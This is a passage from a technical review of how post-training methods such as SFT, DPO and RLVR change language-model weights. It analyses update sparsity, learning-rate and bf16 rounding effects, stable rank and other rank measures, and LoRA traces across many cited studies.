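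The same property of Adam weakens the intuition behind the familiar-text explanation. Familiar text may well produce smaller gradients, but these don't by themselves produce smaller steps. Familiar text could still matter if its gradients are less consistent from one batch to the next, which would shrink the average $m$ relative to $\sqrt{v}$ and make steps cancel over time. None of these studies measured gradient consistency.

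Mukherjee and colleagues also do not give the learning rates for the runs in this comparison, so a low rate could explain the sparse SFT update. Their DPO figures are inconsistent. The text gives 6.8% for Zephyr 7B, while the table gives 7.7% for Zephyr and 6.8% for a DPO run on a Llama model, the same figure it lists for SFT on that model. The paper also doesn't name the checkpoint subtracted from Zephyr. Zephyr's developers ran SFT before DPO, so if Mukherjee and colleagues subtracted the pretrained model, much of the dense update would come from SFT.

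How recently the model wrote its training text seems to have little effect on how many weights change. When Miahi and Belilovsky refreshed the answers used in GRPO training only every 32 steps, more than 98.5% of weights still stayed the same at each step.

### Does longer training fill in the gaps?

In Mukherjee and colleagues' PRIME run, the share of unchanged weights fell gradually and then levelled off near 80%. They point out that R1-Zero trained for more than twenty times as many steps and still had 86.0% of its weights unchanged, and conclude that the number of steps matters mostly early in training.

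R1-Zero is weak support for that. Its learning rate was six times PRIME's. If each of its 10,400 steps was one full-size update in a random direction, the typical weight would have moved about 3 × 10⁻⁴, enough to change the bf16 value of almost any weight below 0.12. The storage format may explain why so many weights still appear unchanged. DeepSeek distributes both V3-Base and R1-Zero mainly in FP8, and converting those files to bf16 does not restore the lost precision. The gaps between FP8 values are about 16 times wider than those between bf16 values, so the same movement would leave most weights above 0.008 unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues describe all their models as bf16, but their figure for R1-Zero is probably not comparable with the others.

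The longest runs in Zhu and colleagues' comparison, however, left fewer weights unchanged. NV-ProRL, which was trained for more than 3,000 steps, and its successor had 38.4% and 36.3% of weights unchanged, compared with 45.5% to 53.8% for three other models built on the same base. Both were also trained on a broader mix of tasks, so training length is not the only difference.

### A controlled test of text against learning rate

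Piskorz and colleagues ran a controlled comparison, which public checkpoints can't provide. They distilled 8-billion-weight Llama teachers into 1-billion-weight Llama students on medical, scientific and arithmetic problems. They varied whether the student or the teacher generated the training text, whether the learning rate was 10⁻⁵ or 5 × 10⁻⁵, and the direction of the KL divergence. They held the other training settings fixed and ran each combination for 150 steps with three random seeds. They counted a weight as unchanged if it moved by less than 10⁻⁶.

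| Learning rate | Weights unchanged (%) |
|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 85.3–89.6 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 51.9–60.0 |

Each range covers both sources of text and both KL directions. In every matched comparison, training on teacher-written text produced updates at least as sparse as training on student-written text did, the opposite of what the familiar-text explanation predicts. The two kinds of text were different, since at the start of training the students gave their own tokens an average probability of about 80%, while the teachers gave those same tokens about 20%.

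The result held without gradient clipping, with the loss estimated from sampled tokens, with a stricter threshold of 10⁻⁸, or with Qwen models. On longer mathematics problems, the best-scoring checkpoint from each 1,000-step run had 92–93% of its weights unchanged at the lower rate and 63–70% at the higher one.

Across six learning rates between 10⁻⁵ and 6 × 10⁻⁵, the share of unchanged weights fell roughly linearly as the learning rate increased. Rounding would produce that pattern, because doubling the learning rate roughly doubles how far each weight moves, and so doubles the size of the largest weight whose stored value changes. If weights close to zero are spread fairly evenly, the share that changes also doubles.

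Sparsity wasn't a sign of having learned less, either. With the forward KL divergence, the students reached 71–73% accuracy at both learning rates.

Piskorz and colleagues show that the author of the text has little effect on sparsity, but they did not vary the kind of signal that scores it. This limits how much their result helps in telling SFT from RLVR. In every run, the teacher scored each token, so the student got detailed guidance whoever wrote the text, whereas RLVR gives one noisy reward for a whole answer. The lowest learning rate they tested was also 20 times the rate used to train many DPO checkpoints.

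### Learning rates behind the 2025 checkpoints

Piskorz and colleagues also looked up the learning rates behind the checkpoints in Mukherjee and colleagues' comparison. The median was 5 × 10⁻⁶ for the SFT models and 5 × 10⁻⁷ for the reinforcement learning and preference models, a tenfold difference. They list R1-Zero's rate as undisclosed, but DeepSeek's peer-reviewed paper gives it as 3 × 10⁻⁶. Sorting the models by learning rate shows how much it explains:

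| Learning rate | Model, method and share unchanged at tolerance 10⁻⁵ (%) |
|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | Tulu 3 8B DPO 81.4; Tulu 3 70B DPO 95.2; Eurus KTO 96.0; Llama 3 KTO 81.2; Eurus-2 PRIME 77.0 |
| 10⁻⁶ | DeepSeekMath GRPO 68.5; Math-Shepherd PPO 80.8; Llama 3 SimPO 76.4 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁶ | Tulu 3 70B SFT, between 6 and 15 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | R1-Zero GRPO 86.0 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | Tulu 3 8B SFT 6.8 |
| 8 × 10⁻⁶ | Mistral ORPO 76.9 |
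| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | Eurus-2 SFT, between 6 and 15 |

Every model trained at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ or below has a sparse update, and most of those trained at higher rates have a dense one. Reinforcement learning may require a low rate, since rates above about 5 × 10⁻⁶ made training unstable in Miahi and Belilovsky's GRPO runs. If so, a sparse update is evidence of reinforcement learning only because it is evidence of a low learning rate, and developers can also run SFT at a low rate.

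Learning rate can't be the whole explanation, though. Tulu 3 70B's SFT used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶, only twice that of the GRPO, PPO and SimPO models, yet at most 15% of its weights were unchanged. In Piskorz and colleagues' models, a fivefold increase in learning rate lowered sparsity by about 30 percentage points, so a twofold increase is unlikely to lower it by more than 50.

The number of updates and their consistency may explain the remaining difference. SFT on a large fixed dataset pushes towards the same kind of answer throughout, so its steps may add up where those of reinforcement learning cancel. If so, the familiar-text explanation is partly right. The learning rate sets the size of each step, while the data and the training signal affect how many steps cancel. No study here directly measures the effect of the data and training signal on cancellation.

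ORPO is harder to explain. It combines an SFT loss on the better answer with a preference term, and its developers applied it directly to the pretrained Mistral 7B. The learning rate was higher than the one used for Tulu 3 8B's SFT, so a learning-rate account predicts a dense update. So does Mukherjee and colleagues' account, because the model trained on prewritten answers with no earlier SFT to make them familiar. Yet 76.9% of its weights stayed the same, and 73.2% did under the stricter tolerance of 10⁻⁸, so the choice of tolerance doesn't explain the result.

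The training software may have kept the weights only in bf16, with no 32-bit master copy. If so, a step of 8 × 10⁻⁶ would almost never change a weight above 0.004, however long the developers trained. Alternatively, the training run may have been short. The recipe's effect can also vary a lot, and a sibling model, Mistral ORPO alpha, had only 53.2% of its weights unchanged. The saved weights alone can't distinguish these explanations, since a missing master copy and a short run can leave the same number of weights unchanged.

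### Does preference optimisation cancel its own gradients?

Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, propose a cause that is specific to DPO. DPO learns from the difference between two answers, so the gradient for each pair is proportional to

$$\Phi = \beta\left(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)\right)$$

Suppose the better answer is "The capital of France is Paris" and the worse one is "The capital of France is Lyon". The first five words contribute the same gradients to both terms, so those gradients cancel in the subtraction and only the last word contributes to the update. SFT on the better answer would use the gradients from all six words. Once two answers diverge, even the words they share follow different text, so their gradients should cancel only in part.

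Sasaki and Sato computed these gradients for five models, from GPT-2 Small to the 9-billion-weight Gemma 2, using 1,000 preference pairs. Between 91% and 95% of the gradient entries were near zero for DPO, compared with 4% to 20% for SFT.

A second kind of concentration developed during training, because a pair contributes almost nothing more once the model ranks it correctly by a wide margin. In the first epoch (one pass through the data), the most influential 10% of pairs carried 11–12% of the pairs' total weight in the 7- and 8-billion-weight models. By the third epoch, the top 10% carried 44% in Mistral 7B and 52% in Llama 3 8B.

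There are several gaps between these findings and a count of unchanged weights:

- They measured gradients at the starting model, before any training, and did not say how small an entry had to be to count as near zero. The DPO gradient also carries the factor $\beta$, which the SFT gradient lacks. If $\beta$ were 0.1, every DPO entry would be ten times smaller, and more of them would fall below any fixed cut-off.
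- Adam rescales each weight's gradient by its own recent size. A small entry that is consistently small can still produce a full-size step, so only entries that are exactly zero, or too small for Adam's $\epsilon$, are sure to leave a weight alone.
- Different pairs affect different weights. Sasaki and Sato's theorem limits the number of weights that change to the number of decisive pairs times the number of nonzero entries per pair. If each pair affects 8% of the weights, thirteen decisive pairs are enough to make the limit larger than the whole model.

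Cancellation also requires the two answers to overlap, as Sasaki and Sato acknowledge. It may weaken the training signal from DPO, and perhaps from ORPO's preference term, but not from ORPO's SFT loss. The DPO models in the 2025 comparison all used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. At that rate, a weight near 0.01 needs more than 60 full-size steps in one direction before its stored value changes, so rounding would hide much of the update even without cancellation.

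## How many directions does an update use?

An update's directions are the separate input-output routes that SVD finds in it. Their number is a different property from the number of weights the update changes. If training changes only the 1,000 diagonal entries of a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix, 99.9% of the weights stay the same, but the update has 1,000 directions. Adding the same small amount to all million weights instead would give an update with one direction.

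The strict rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values. For an update from ordinary training, it is almost always close to the maximum, because noisy gradients and rounding add small changes in every direction. Researchers therefore use softer measures of rank, which can give very different answers for the same update.

### Four measures of rank

Let $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots \ge s_r$ be the singular values of an update matrix, where $r$ is the smaller of its two dimensions. The update's energy is its squared Frobenius norm, $\sum_j s_j^2$, and direction $i$ accounts for a share $p_i = s_i^2 / \sum_j s_j^2$ of it.

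- The **threshold count** is the number of directions at least 1% as strong as the strongest one.
- The **90% energy rank** is the smallest number of directions, taken from the strongest down, that together hold 90% of the energy.
- The **entropy effective rank** is $\exp(-\sum_i q_i \ln q_i)$, where $q_i = s_i / \sum_j s_j$. It equals $r$ if all directions are equally strong and 1 if there is only one.
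- The **stable rank** is $\sum_i s_i^2 / s_1^2$, or $1/p_1$. It depends only on the share of energy in the strongest direction.

An update with 1,000 directions, one of strength 10 and 999 of strength 1, has a total energy of 10² + 999 × 1² = 1,099.

| Measure | Directions | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | 1,000 | 100% |
| Entropy effective rank | 986 | 98.6% |
| 90% energy rank | 891 | 89.1% |
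| Stable rank | 11 | 1.1% |

The strongest direction holds only 9% of the energy, so most of the update lies in the long tail of weak directions. But that direction is ten times as strong as any other, and only the stable rank reflects this clearly. Only one direction stands out even though the stable rank is 11, so the stable rank doesn't count such directions. The threshold count depends heavily on its cut-off, and would fall from 1,000 to 1 if the cut-off rose from 1% to 11% of the strongest direction.

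### Nearly full rank, yet one direction is enough?

Mukherjee and colleagues reported that the updates they measured had nearly full rank. The rank was 99.8% of the maximum for Tulu 3 8B after DPO, 99.5% for Eurus-2 after PRIME, 99.4% for DeepSeekMath after GRPO and 99.2% for a Llama 3 model after KTO. The paper does not state the threshold for counting a singular value, and it gives no figure for SFT. An update whose changed entries are scattered across a large matrix almost always has close to full rank, whatever produced it. These percentages therefore rule out a simple low-rank update, but they can't be used to distinguish one training method from another.

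Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, came to what sounds like the opposite conclusion. They tested how much of a model's improvement survives if only one direction of each matrix's update remains:

1. They subtracted the base model from the trained model and applied SVD to each matrix's update.
2. They discarded everything except the strongest direction, then scaled it up until its norm matched that of the whole update.
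3. They added the result to the base model and divided its accuracy by that of the fully trained model.

For models trained with reinforcement learning, the average ratio was 99.17%. The paper also compares five training methods on MATH500. DAPO is a variant of GRPO.

| Training | Average norm of the update | Strongest direction's share of the norm | Accuracy with that direction alone, as % of the full model's |
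|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR (DAPO) | 0.01 | 19.3% | 100% |
| DPO | 0.79 | 11.4% | 62.3% |
| On-policy distillation | 1.46 | 10.5% | 56.4% |
| SFT | 10.75 | 7.7% | 2.5% |
| Distillation on prewritten answers | 21.24 | 12.6% | 1.5% |

Cai and colleagues conclude that this "rank-1 dominance" is distinctive of reinforcement learning. But accuracy also falls with each increase in update size across the rows. The SFT update is about 1,000 times larger than the RLVR one, although the paper gives learning rates that differ only tenfold. Scaling the strongest SFT direction to the full norm makes it 13 times stronger than it was after training. This probably broke the model, since the accuracy ratio is 2.5% and a base model with no update would do far better. The test therefore doesn't establish that SFT needs many directions. That would require comparing RLVR and SFT updates of similar size, or searching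 for the best scale in each case.

The 99% figure also credits the edited model with what the base model could already do. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-8B-Base scored 73.9% on competition mathematics before RLVR and 88.5% after. On those figures, the untouched base model would already score 84% by Cai and colleagues' ratio, and a ratio of 99.17% would mean recovering about 95% of the gain, which is still a large share.

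The scaling step explains why this result doesn't contradict the full-rank finding. In the RLVR row, the strongest direction has 19.3% of the norm and so only about 4% of the energy. Scaling it to match the full norm makes the change along that direction about five times as large as in training. When Cai and colleagues varied the strength, accuracy peaked at about 0.7 of the full norm, still more than three times the original strength. Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026) say in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* that without scaling the direction would be too weak to have an effect. In the 1,000-direction example, the same procedure would raise the strongest direction from 10 to 33 and delete the other 999. The experiments therefore show that amplifying one direction can reproduce most of the gain, but the update that training produced still spreads its energy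 over many directions.

Several other directions also improved the model when Cai and colleagues tried them one at a time, though less than the strongest did. This resembles the retraining experiments in which many different small sets of weights could each learn the task. In *Spectral Rewiring for Exploration, Purification, and Model Merging*, Zhilong Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept over 99% of post-training performance by retaining only a compact part of the update, expressed in the base model's own directions. That part contains about 0.58% as many numbers as the model has weights. If it is a square block within a square matrix, its rank could still be about 7.6% of the maximum, or roughly 300 in a matrix with 4,096 directions, so a compact update isn't necessarily close to rank one.

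### What the weaker directions do

Ye and colleagues tested whether the discarded directions mattered for anything besides mathematics. They applied the same edit once, after training, to five models and measured instruction following, general knowledge and safety. Qwen2.5-32B trained with DAPO fell from 53.4% to 46.7% on instruction following and from 86.6% to 82.2% on a safety test. Most of the other models lost a few points on most tests.

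They conclude that the weaker directions preserve the model's other abilities. But the exaggerated push along one direction probably did some damage that the full update avoids, which would explain at least part of the loss. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which appears to be the starting point for one of the five, scored 78.7% on instruction following and 78.3% on safety. After the edit, the scores were 74.6% and 73.2%. The starting model had none of the update's directions, strong or weak, so their absence can't by itself explain why the edited model did worse.

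The exception is a Llama model whose safety score rose from 45.2% to 66.1% after the edit. Its developer had applied SFT, then GRPO, then SFT on distilled reasoning. Ye and colleagues suggest that the edit partly reversed the forgetting that SFT had caused.

### Rank one over time is a different claim

Wei and colleagues also report that RLVR updates are rank one, but they measure the rank of a different matrix. They saved a checkpoint at each of 500 GRPO steps. For each weight matrix, they flattened the update at every checkpoint into a row and stacked the rows. If this stack has rank one, the weights move along a straight line during training, but the update itself can still have any rank. For example, if every step added the same full-rank matrix, the stack would have rank one but the final update would have full rank.

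On three Qwen models, keeping only the main direction of weight change preserved nearly all the accuracy gain. For most weight matrices, progress along this direction was nearly linear, with an $R^2$ above 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit. In one representative matrix of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, this direction accounted for 81.4% of the variance captured by the top five directions.

These two figures are much less impressive when compared with a random walk, in which every step goes in an unrelated direction. If the weights took such a walk in a space with millions of dimensions, the leading component would hold about 84% of the variance in the top five components, and progress along it would follow a quarter of a sine wave. A straight line fits that curve with an $R^2$ of about 0.96. Steps with no preferred direction would therefore produce roughly the same near-linear movement with one leading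 component.

Wei and colleagues' predictions are better evidence that the direction is real. They extended the line from the first 75 steps on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to step 500 without further training. The predicted model scored 71.6% on mathematics, compared with 71.5% for the model that completed the training. The model predicted for step 100 already scored 67.8%, so most of the gain came early, but following a random line further probably wouldn't add another 3.8 points. They tested only GRPO on mathematics with Qwen models and didn't compare it with SFT, so the result can't yet help identify the training method.

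### A noise baseline for every measure

The most careful test so far of whether rank depends on what a model learned is the study that Altaf published in October 2026. Altaf computed each measure for an update and for a random matrix of the same shape. For an $m$-by-$n$ matrix of independent random numbers, the stable rank is close to

$$\frac{mn}{(\sqrt m + \sqrt n)^2}$$

which is a quarter of the maximum for a square matrix. The example above, with a stable rank of 11 out of 1,000, is therefore about 23 times more concentrated than noise, which would have a stable rank of about 250.

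Altaf then fine-tuned two small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M, on four kinds of text: instructions with answers (SFT), Wikipedia articles, Python code, and Wikipedia articles with the words in random order. Altaf used the same optimiser settings and number of training tokens in each case, and kept the weights in 32 bits because a first attempt in bf16 had lost most of the changes to rounding.

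For Qwen, Altaf also ran DPO from the SFT model on 10,000 preference pairs, then ran a control with the better and worse answers swapped in a random half of the pairs. The control data contains the same text but no overall preference to learn. On held-out pairs, the real DPO model favoured the better answer 65% of the time, and the control model did so 51% of the time, about chance.

The table gives each measure as a fraction of the maximum, averaged over the attention and feed-forward matrices.

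| Matrix | Threshold count, Qwen | Entropy effective rank, Qwen | 90% energy rank, Qwen | Stable rank, Qwen | Stable rank, SmolLM2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT update | 0.973 | 0.816 | 0.541 | 0.097 | 0.025 |
| Wikipedia update | 0.972 | 0.810 | 0.531 | 0.093 | 0.020 |
| Code update | 0.975 | 0.817 | 0.543 | 0.094 | 0.034 |
| Scrambled-text update | 0.941 | 0.745 | 0.440 | 0.042 | 0.009 |
| DPO update | 0.966 | 0.810 | 0.536 | 0.053 | – |
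| DPO update, half the labels swapped | 0.967 | 0.811 | 0.537 | 0.055 | – |
| Pretrained weights | 0.976 | 0.846 | 0.590 | 0.178 | 0.140 |
| Random matrix | 0.996 | 0.928 | 0.716 | 0.436 | 0.354 |

The SFT update is almost indistinguishable from noise by the threshold count, but by stable rank it is 4.5 times more concentrated than noise for Qwen and about 14 times more concentrated for SmolLM2. It is also more concentrated than the pretrained weights.

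Instruction training does not give weight updates a distinctive stable rank. On Qwen, the stable ranks for SFT, Wikipedia and code differ by less than 0.005, and the confidence interval for each difference includes zero. On SmolLM2, the differences are larger than those between random seeds, but the stable rank for SFT lies between those for Wikipedia and code.

The amount of training matters at least as much. Python files are long, so the code run on Qwen took only about 680 optimiser steps, compared with 1,840 for SFT. When Altaf trained on more code to match the SFT step count, the stable rank rose from 0.094 to 0.114, which is more than the difference between any two of the three kinds of ordinary data.

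DPO's stable rank is about half that of SFT on Qwen. Learned preferences don't explain the difference, because the swapped-label control has almost the same stable rank as DPO. Altaf also compared the 16 strongest output directions of each update, on a scale where 1 means the same set and unrelated sets score 0.02 to 0.04. The real DPO update overlapped with the control about as much (0.27) as with a second DPO run on a different seed and data sample (0.28). DPO used a quarter of SFT's learning rate, fewer than a third as many steps and a different starting model, any of which could explain its lower stable rank. Training on scrambled text gave an even lower value, so a stable rank near 0.05 wouldn't identify DPO.

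It is unknown why scrambled text produces the most concentrated update. The model can learn little from scrambled text except how common each word is, and Altaf suspected that the strongest direction raised the probability of frequent words. But the strongest directions of the SFT and code updates also line up with word frequency in the later layers, so word frequency can't be the whole explanation.

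Ye and colleagues offer a reason to expect concentrated updates. For a layer that multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix, the gradient from one token is

$$\nabla_W = \delta\, x^\top$$

where $\delta$ is the error signal that reaches the layer's output. Each such gradient has exactly one direction, and they argue that this supports rank-1 dominance in RLVR. But a sum over thousands of tokens can have any rank, and the formula is the same for SFT, so it can't explain a difference between methods. It does fit Altaf's finding that every kind of fine-tuning gives an update more concentrated than noise.

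Altaf, an independent researcher working alone, ran everything on one small graphics card. The models had at most half a billion weights, the DPO test used only one model, and there was no controlled reinforcement learning run. Results from larger released models don't contradict the finding. In seven pairs of base and instruction-tuned models of up to 8 billion weights, the stable rank ranged from 0.039 to 0.280, a sevenfold spread among models with broadly the same purpose. Qi and colleagues found stable ranks between 6.6 and 382 directions across 42 comparisons covering SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, and no clear difference between algorithms in the updates' geometry. The highest stable rank came from SFT on Xiaomi's MiMo-7B. A random 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, a common shape in models of that size, would have a stable rank of about 1,024.

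Another of Altaf's tests shows that singular values alone don't determine whether an update improves a model. Post-training raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 59.5% to 64.5%. Altaf also gave the base model an update with exactly the same singular values but random directions. Every measure in this section is identical for the two updates, but the second lowered the base model's accuracy to 5.8%.

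### LoRA leaves a clear trace

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) does leave a trace that rank can identify. Instead of adjusting a whole matrix, the developer freezes it and trains two thin matrices whose product is the update:

$$\Delta W = \gamma A B, \qquad A \in \mathbb{R}^{m \times k},\quad B \in \mathbb{R}^{k \times n}$$

Here $\gamma$ is a fixed scale and $k$ is the rank the developer chose. With $k = 16$ and a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The product has at most 16 directions, and normally exactly 16. Developers often merge the product into the original weights before release, so the published model looks like any other. Subtracting the base weights recovers the product, and its singular values drop sharply after the sixteenth. If the drop comes after the same number of singular values in every matrix that changed, that number is almost certainly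 the rank the developer chose.

Rounding the merged weights to the storage format adds faint full-rank noise to the update. Suppose the weights are all near 0.01, where neighbouring bf16 values are 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ apart. Independent rounding errors at that spacing would form a noise matrix whose strongest direction has a strength of about 0.002. If the LoRA update is 1% of the size of the original matrix, with its energy spread evenly over 16 directions, each direction has a strength of about 0.1. This is about 45 times stronger than the noise, so the drop after the 16th direction is easy to see.

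In this example, the strict rank is close to 4,096. The threshold count is about 1,800 because much of the rounding noise is more than 1% as strong as the strongest direction. The stable rank is about 16, but only because the directions are equally strong. Plotting the singular values in order is more reliable than any of these summaries.

Later training of all the weights can hide the drop. Adding a second update $F$ to the LoRA update $L$ shifts each singular value by at most the strength of $F$'s strongest direction, $s_1(F)$, a result known as Weyl's inequality. A gap after direction $k$ is therefore certain to survive if

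$$s_k(L) > 2\, s_1(F)$$

In Cai and colleagues' averages, the RLVR update's strongest direction had a strength of about 0.002 (19.3% of 0.01), so it would leave LoRA directions of strength 0.1 plainly visible. Their SFT update's strongest direction had a strength of about 0.8, so it could easily hide them. A second LoRA stage would only move the drop, since updates of rank 16 and 8, for example, add up to at most 24 directions. If the developer published the checkpoint from before the full training, subtracting the base from that checkpoint would reveal the LoRA stage.

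A sharp drop shows that something limited the rank, but not which loss the developer used, because SFT, DPO and GRPO can all be used with LoRA. Someone could also produce the drop by fine-tuning every weight and then discarding the weak directions, as Cai and colleagues did in their experiments.

*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024) found that full fine-tuning updates need 10 to 100 times the usual LoRA rank to capture 90% of their energy, so an ordinary SFT update is unlikely to be mistaken for a merged LoRA. Altaf reports that Shuttleworth and colleagues (2025) found that LoRA also gives the fine-tuned matrices themselves new dominant directions, which are absent after full fine-tuning. This sign may help when the exact base model is uncertain.

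A 2025 study by John Schulman and Thinking Machines found that LoRA matches full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning even at small ranks. This gives developers a reason to use LoRA for RLVR, so a low-rank update shouldn't count as evidence against reinforcement learning.

Ye and colleagues also trained a rank-1 LoRA with GRPO and compared it with the strongest direction from full training. They report a similarity near zero, but the formula they print would give a value near zero even for two identical large matrices. In their more informative comparison of angles, the LoRA update agrees better with full training on the output side than on the input side.

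Paul (2026) used stable rank and other features of LoRA updates to tell training objectives apart, which may be the most relevant result for identifying methods. Altaf found no such separation in full fine-tuning, either between real and swapped preferences or between instructions and ordinary text. If Paul's result holds for adapters from other developers, a merged LoRA could be more informative about the training objective than an update to all the weights.

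## Which layers and weights change, and does the method or the base model decide?

Comparing the two checkpoints also shows which layers, matrices and individual weights changed. This would help identify the training method if each method tended to change a different part of the network.

### Layers and matrix types

Mukherjee and colleagues mapped which weights changed in one DPO model and one PRIME model. In both, the share of unchanged weights was similar across nearly all layers and across all attention and feed-forward matrices, but the normalisation layers hardly changed.

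Rounding may explain the exception. Normalisation weights usually start pretraining at 1, far above the size of a typical matrix weight. A weight slightly above 1 must move about 0.004 before its bf16 value changes. At the learning rate used to train both models, 5 × 10⁻⁷, that takes about 7,800 full-size steps in one direction.

*PRISM* (2026) compared reinforcement learning with mid-training, an earlier stage that taught the models to write long chains of reasoning. It counted a weight as changed if it moved by at least 1% of its value. Mid-training changed more than 90% of the weights, and reinforcement learning changed about 5%. One of the models, Nemotron-H, combines attention layers with Mamba layers, which carry information along the text in a different way. Reinforcement learning changed 6.5% of its attention weights, 5.5% of its feed-forward weights and 6.1% of its Mamba weights.

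Within those components, the value and output matrices of the attention block had the largest share of changed weights, at 5.6% to 8.5%. The ranking was the same whether or not mid-training came first, and *PRISM* attributes it to the optimisation process. But the 1% threshold is relative to each weight's size, so the same movement is more likely to count as a change in a small weight, and matrices with smaller weights would rank higher under any training method.

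Studies that measure the size of the change, instead of counting weights, disagree about depth:

- *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that SFT on OLMo 2 13B barely moved the early layers and moved later layers more and more after the midpoint. The paper's explanation is that gradients weaken on their way back to the early layers. If the training used Adam, this is doubtful, because Adam largely cancels differences in gradient size.
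- *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on coding problems spread the squared weight change almost evenly over layers 2 to 63 of a large model.

The contrast might come from the method, but the models, data and learning rates also differ. Mid-training in *PRISM* changed all layers broadly, so supervised training doesn't always produce a late-layer peak.

Comparisons between attention and feed-forward matrices need a baseline too, because feed-forward matrices hold most of the weights. *Weight Patching* (2026) found larger average changes in the feed-forward blocks of three instruction-tuned Llama models, and concluded that instruction following relies more on those blocks. *Beyond Endpoint Gains* (2026) found that feed-forward matrices held 87.8% of the update's energy in a released medical model, but they also held 87.4% of the weights compared. The energy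 was therefore spread almost exactly in proportion to the number of weights, although the attention matrices changed more relative to their own size.

*The Weight of Silence* (2026) reports that feed-forward layers account for a similar share, 86.2%, of the weight change in a chess model trained with reinforcement learning through LoRA, and calls the change concentrated. That share may only reflect the number of weights in those layers. It is more unusual that the gate, one of the three feed-forward matrices, accounts for 56.5% of the total change. The three matrices normally have equal numbers of weights, so an even split would give the gate about 29%.

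For Qwen3-14B, Bai and colleagues compared the parts of the network directly:

| Part of the network | Changed after SFT on short answers (%) | Changed after SFT on long reasoning (%) | Changed after reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token embeddings | 97.04 | 97.04 | 97.03 |
| Transformer layers | 97.87 | 97.84 | 97.94 |
| Output head | 97.89 | 97.88 | 97.94 |

They suggest that reinforcement learning mainly adjusts the output head, the matrix that turns the network's final state into token scores. The head's lead over SFT is at most 0.06 points, too small to support that. Their starting model is also probably mismatched, which further weakens the comparison.

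The map can show whether the developer froze part of the network. *What Broke & Why* (2026) compared reinforcement learning through LoRA on a 32-billion-weight model with full fine-tuning of a 14-billion-weight one. The LoRA run left the embeddings, output head and normalisation layers unchanged. If a model's embeddings and output head match the base bit for bit while its other matrices differ, that suggests LoRA or deliberate freezing. Unchanged normalisation layers are weaker evidence, because rounding can hide changes to them in full fine-tuning.

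### Weight changes and behaviour changes

Several 2026 studies locate the effect of reinforcement learning in the middle or late layers, but most of them measured behaviour or internal activations instead of weights. *Correctness vs Efficiency* measured both weights and behaviour. The weights changed almost uniformly across layers, so they did not show which layers mattered most for behaviour. When the study combined layers from the model before training with layers from the model after training, it found that the middle half accounted for the change in behaviour.

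*What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) used layer swaps on models that process images and text, and traced the gains to the middle and late layers. Freezing the late layers during training eliminated the gains. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) found that GRPO reorganised the activations of Qwen2.5-1.5B most around layer 12. Activations in layer 12 also depend on every earlier layer, so this doesn't show that the weights there changed most.

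The best comparison across methods looks at attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block. In *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, Gupta and Gupta (2026) trained one Qwen2.5-1.5B checkpoint separately with GRPO, SFT and DPO. They tested whether each model followed its prompt when the prompt contradicted what the model had memorised, then disabled the 336 heads one at a time to find the eight that mattered most.

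Each trained model shared seven or eight of those heads with the starting model, whereas two random sets of eight would share about 0.2 heads on average. A separate memory-recall task shared none of them, so the same heads don't matter for every task. The GRPO result is the least informative, because GRPO hardly changed this behaviour. DPO changed it a great deal, and the DPO model still shared seven of the eight heads. For this behaviour, the important heads depended much more on the task and the starting model than on the training method.

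### Do separate runs change the same weights?

Mukherjee and colleagues also compared individual weights. If $I_1$ and $I_2$ are the sets of weights that two runs changed, the overlap from the first run's side is

$$o_1 = \frac{|I_1 \cap I_2|}{|I_1|}$$

Two DPO runs on Tulu 3 8B with different random seeds each changed 36.7% of the weights. About 60.5% of the weights that the first run changed also changed in the second. If the second run had picked its weights at random, this overlap would be 36.7%, the share of all weights it changed.

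They then compared DPO with PRIME on Eurus-2 7B, with different data and seeds. PRIME changed 23.0% of all weights but 59.1% of the weights that DPO changed. They conclude that the starting model contains a partly transferable set of weights that training tends to change.

Zhu and colleagues compared five RLVR models built on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. They used the Jaccard overlap, which divides the number of weights changed in both runs by the number changed in at least one:

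$$J = \frac{|I_1 \cap I_2|}{|I_1 \cup I_2|}$$

Suppose two runs each change 60 of the same 100 weights. By chance, 36 weights would change in both runs and 84 in at least one, so the overlap $J$ would be 36/84, or 0.43. If 44 changed in both, 76 would change in at least one, and $J$ would be 0.58. Both values are close to the actual averages. In the 13th layer, the overlap was between 0.55 and 0.60 for all seven matrices, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance.

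The runs may be less independent than Zhu and colleagues suggest. They describe the training data as disjoint, but two of the models are successive versions of NV-ProRL, and the paper's table lists the same data mix for both.

The changed weights also formed stripes. In the query, key and value matrices of the attention block, whole rows changed in most runs while neighbouring rows did not. The output matrix had the same pattern in its columns. Each row computes one number inside an attention head and each column reads one, so a stripe corresponds to one internal channel. In a separate training run, the stripes were visible by step 240 and persisted to step 1,200. Llama and Mistral models had similar stripes.

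### Could small weights explain the overlap?

Both chance baselines treat every weight as equally likely to change, but in bf16 small weights change more easily. *Closing the BF16-FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding* (2026) reports weight magnitudes for what appears to be the base model of the five RLVR runs. The middle half of its transformer weights are between 0.012 and 0.045. A weight at the top of that range must move four times as far as one at the bottom before its stored value changes.

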